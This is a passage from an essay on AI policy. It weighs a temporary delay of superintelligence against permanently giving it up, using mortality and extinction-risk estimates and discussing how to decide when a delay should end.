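The harm from a delay is limited. Even if superintelligence would end all death, a ten-year delay would lead to the deaths of about 7.6% of the people now alive. On Ord's figures, it would also add about 0.8 percentage points of extinction risk from other causes. If delaying removed a 20% AI risk entirely, a delay of less than about 25 years would save more of the people now alive than would die because of it.

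Permanent abstention has no such limit. Everyone now alive would lose whatever extra years of life AI could have provided. If the risk from other dangers stayed at 7% per century, humanity would have about a 48% chance of surviving the next ten centuries. Targeted mitigation could improve those odds, but it might not protect people from a black ball. Bostrom calls a permanent end to all technological progress an existential catastrophe. Giving up only superintelligence would sacrifice much less, because medicine and other research could continue, but humanity might still lose an enormous benefit forever.

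A delay therefore needs a way to end, or it could turn into abstention by default, as Barnett fears. Its supporters could ask each year whether the last one had lowered AI risk enough to justify another. Nobody can measure that risk to within a percentage point, so they would have to judge whether safety research was making real progress. Another year is easy to justify while AI risk is high and falling quickly, but the decision becomes much harder once the risk has fallen to a few percent, or if research stalls while the risk is still large.
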